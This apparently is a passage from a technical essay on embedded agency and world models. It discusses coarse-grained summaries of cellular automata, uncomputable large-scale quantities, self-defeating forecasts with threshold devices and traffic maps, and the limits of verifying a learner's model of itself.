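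Israeli and Goldenfeld got a better result from a universal automaton with 14 cell states, designed by Jürgen Albert and Karel Culik. It has a summary with four states that never change, which captures three types of persistent structure. But the design leaves part of the rule table open, and Israeli and Goldenfeld filled the gaps with instructions to leave the cell as it is, which may have made unchanging structures easier to find.

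Summaries are much more common than chance would suggest. With blocks of two cells, about a third of the elementary rules had a black-and-white summary. Among randomly chosen rules with four cell states, about one in 16 million did. Israeli and Goldenfeld think this is because the rule tables for blocks have low Kolmogorov complexity. For blocks of three, the table has 512 entries of three bits each, or 1,536 bits, but a short program can generate all of it from the original 8-bit rule. In their experiments, rules with simpler tables were more likely to have a summary. They infer that almost every cellular automaton has one at a large enough scale. Many of these summaries are of the blank kind, though the trend was similar when they allowed only groupings that divide the states equally.

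An embedded learner could therefore have a reliable summary of itself even if the only way to find out the details is to run it, but it would still have to find that summary. Israeli and Goldenfeld knew the exact rule of every automaton they studied. The number of possible groupings also rises very quickly with block size, and there are already more than four billion ways to label the possible five-cell blocks black or white.

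### Large-scale behaviour that no program can compute

Some summaries are no easier to predict than the details. *More Really is Different* (Gu, Weedbrook and colleagues, 2008) proves this for the Ising lattice, a grid of spins introduced as a model of magnets. Each spin is 0 or 1 and interacts only with its four nearest neighbours. The same block of interactions repeats across an infinite grid, so a short list of numbers describes all the interactions.

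Gu and colleagues choose the interactions so that the lowest-energy state contains the whole history of a cellular automaton, step by step. A magnetic field along one edge sets the starting pattern. If the automaton can run any program, the program's result may determine how many cells are alive in the long run, and no program can calculate this number in every case.

They then make the number show up in an average by adding "magnifier" blocks, which pass on a cell's value and also fill a large area with copies of it. If these areas cover 99% of the grid, the overall share of 1s is within 0.01 of the share of live cells. This overall share is the magnetisation, a single number for an infinite system. No program can calculate it for every such grid, even though the interactions are completely known.

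Physicists often coarse-grain a material's description, replacing it with a less detailed one, and repeat this until the description stops changing. The final description, or fixed point, identifies the material's phase. In *Uncomputably Complex Renormalisation Group Flows*, Watson, Onorati and Cubitt (2021) construct such a procedure for a quantum system on a grid. A program can carry out each step efficiently, and the descriptions always approach one of two fixed points, but no program can determine in every case which one.

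In a chaotic system, tiny differences in the starting values grow quickly, so prediction fails because nobody knows those values exactly. In Watson and colleagues' system, even knowing them exactly doesn't help. Two descriptions can stay very close for a number of steps that no program can calculate, then suddenly move towards different fixed points. A learner that built its higher levels this way could calculate each level from the one below without being able to tell where the sequence leads.

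Both proofs need infinite systems. Gu and colleagues accept that most scientists would consider any finite system computable, but reply that concepts such as phase transitions, which strictly apply only to infinite systems, are essential for understanding real materials. The reply is fair for physics but less relevant to a robot with a finite memory. For the robot, the proofs are mainly a warning that averages aren't necessarily easy to predict. The proofs are compatible with Israeli and Goldenfeld's results, which concern summaries chosen because they are predictable, whereas someone who wants to know the magnetisation can't choose a different quantity.

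### When something reads the forecast

*Embedded Agency via Abstraction* calls self-defeating prediction the biggest barrier to a theory of embedded world models. Its example is a troll in the transport department who checks an online traffic map and then closes roads to make the map wrong. A traffic map is a coarse model, so coarseness alone does not prevent self-defeating predictions.

The threshold device, which emits 1 if the learner's forecast is below 0.5 and 0 otherwise, leads to the same conclusion. (The post doesn't include the calculations for this device, but they follow from its rule.) Suppose the learner announces only "probably 1" or "probably 0" instead of a number. If the device then emits the opposite, whichever the learner announces will be wrong. Rounding the forecast to the nearest tenth doesn't help either, because the device's output still jumps from 1 to 0 between forecasts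 of 0.4 and 0.5.

A coarse forecast can succeed if the device reads only the detailed forecast. When the learner uses Laplace's rule, the device alternates between 0 and 1, so every pair of symbols contains exactly one 1. This summary stays correct only while the learner doesn't use it in the detailed forecasts. When a pair starts with 0, the summary implies that the next symbol is 1. If the learner then forecasts 1, the device emits another 0 and the summary is false.

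Noise can help where rounding doesn't. Suppose the device misreads the forecast p by a random amount, spread evenly between −0.1 and 0.1, and emits 1 if its reading is below 0.5. For forecasts between 0.4 and 0.6, the probability of a 1 is

R(p) = (0.6 − p)/0.2.

This probability is 0.75 for a forecast of 0.45 and 0.25 for a forecast of 0.55. The response no longer jumps, so a forecast of 0.5 is correct, though the learner still needs one bit per symbol. With a threshold of 0.8 and the same noise, the correct forecast is 0.75, and each symbol takes 0.81 bits on average. Without the noise, the device with the 0.8 threshold would have no correct forecast either.

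The learner might not find this forecast by simple trial and error, because the response is so steep. If it starts at 0.51 and each new forecast is the actual probability that resulted from the last one, its forecasts are 0.51, 0.45, 0.75, 0, 1, 0 and so on. It does better if it moves only a tenth of the way towards the actual probability each time, which gives 0.51, 0.504 and 0.5016. The learner would need many observations to estimate the actual probability at each stage.

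It also matters where the noise comes from. Suppose the device reads perfectly, and the learner adds the noise to 0.5 before announcing it. Each announcement is then wrong in the usual way, because the device emits a 1 if the learner announces 0.47 and a 0 if it announces 0.53. Only the 0.5 that the learner kept to itself matches how often 1s occur.

*Embedded Agency via Abstraction* suggests randomising a traffic map's recommendations, because a recommended route fills up if everyone follows it. Suppose 1,000 drivers choose between two roads that take 10 and 15 minutes when empty, and each driver adds 0.02 minutes to the travel time on their road. If the map sends everyone down the first road, that road takes 30 minutes and the other takes 15. If it sends each driver down the first road with probability 0.625, both take about 22.5 minutes, and the map can correctly predict equal times. This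 works for drivers who follow their recommendations, but it wouldn't stop the troll, who can close a road after the map publishes its forecast.

A commenter on the post wondered whether a probability that comes from this kind of feedback is the same as ordinary uncertainty. The learner gives a coin toss a probability of 0.5 because it lacks information about the toss, but it gives the noisy device's output 0.5 because any other forecast would be wrong. Another participant expected some interpretation of probability to cover both cases. The code length is the same in both, but the difference matters to a learner deciding what to find out, because more information about the toss would improve its forecast and more information about the device's rule would not.

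### Checking that a summary is right

A proposed summary of a cellular automaton is easy to check. With black and white cells in blocks of three, there are only 512 combinations of three neighbouring blocks, and a program can try them all. If the coarse rule works for one step in every case, it works for any number of steps. A program can check in a similar way whether a finite Markov chain is lumpable.

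Nothing similar works for every learner. Gu and colleagues use Rice's theorem, which states that no program can decide any non-trivial question about how programs' outputs depend on their inputs. For example, no method can tell for every program whether it squares its input, although we can often tell for a particular one.

This argument about self-models is not in their paper, but it uses the same idea. Suppose a robot works and rests in alternate hours. It also runs some program B in the background, one step per hour, and if B halts, the robot rests forever. The summary "this robot alternates between work and rest" stays true forever if and only if B never halts. A general test for such summaries could therefore be used to decide whether any given program halts, which no program can do for all programs. The robot can discover that its summary is wrong if the pattern breaks, but a thousand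 days of alternating don't prove that the pattern will last.

The argument assumes that the robot has unlimited memory. If its memory is finite and it receives no input, it eventually returns to an earlier state and repeats itself, so a program can check the summary by running a copy of the robot until it repeats. With 100 bits of memory, this could take 2¹⁰⁰ steps, or about 40 trillion years at a billion steps per second. A coarser self-model is smaller but not, in general, easier to confirm.

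Engineers can avoid much of this difficulty by building systems whose summaries are reliable. *Embedded Agency via Abstraction* gives the example of a logic gate, which treats both 0.01 and 0.02 volts as a zero and gives a wrong output only when there is too much noise, which is rare. Chip designers group voltages this way so that we can predict a chip's behaviour from 0s and 1s without measuring every voltage. A learner that runs on such a chip and has a copy of its own program therefore already has a very accurate coarse model of its hardware.
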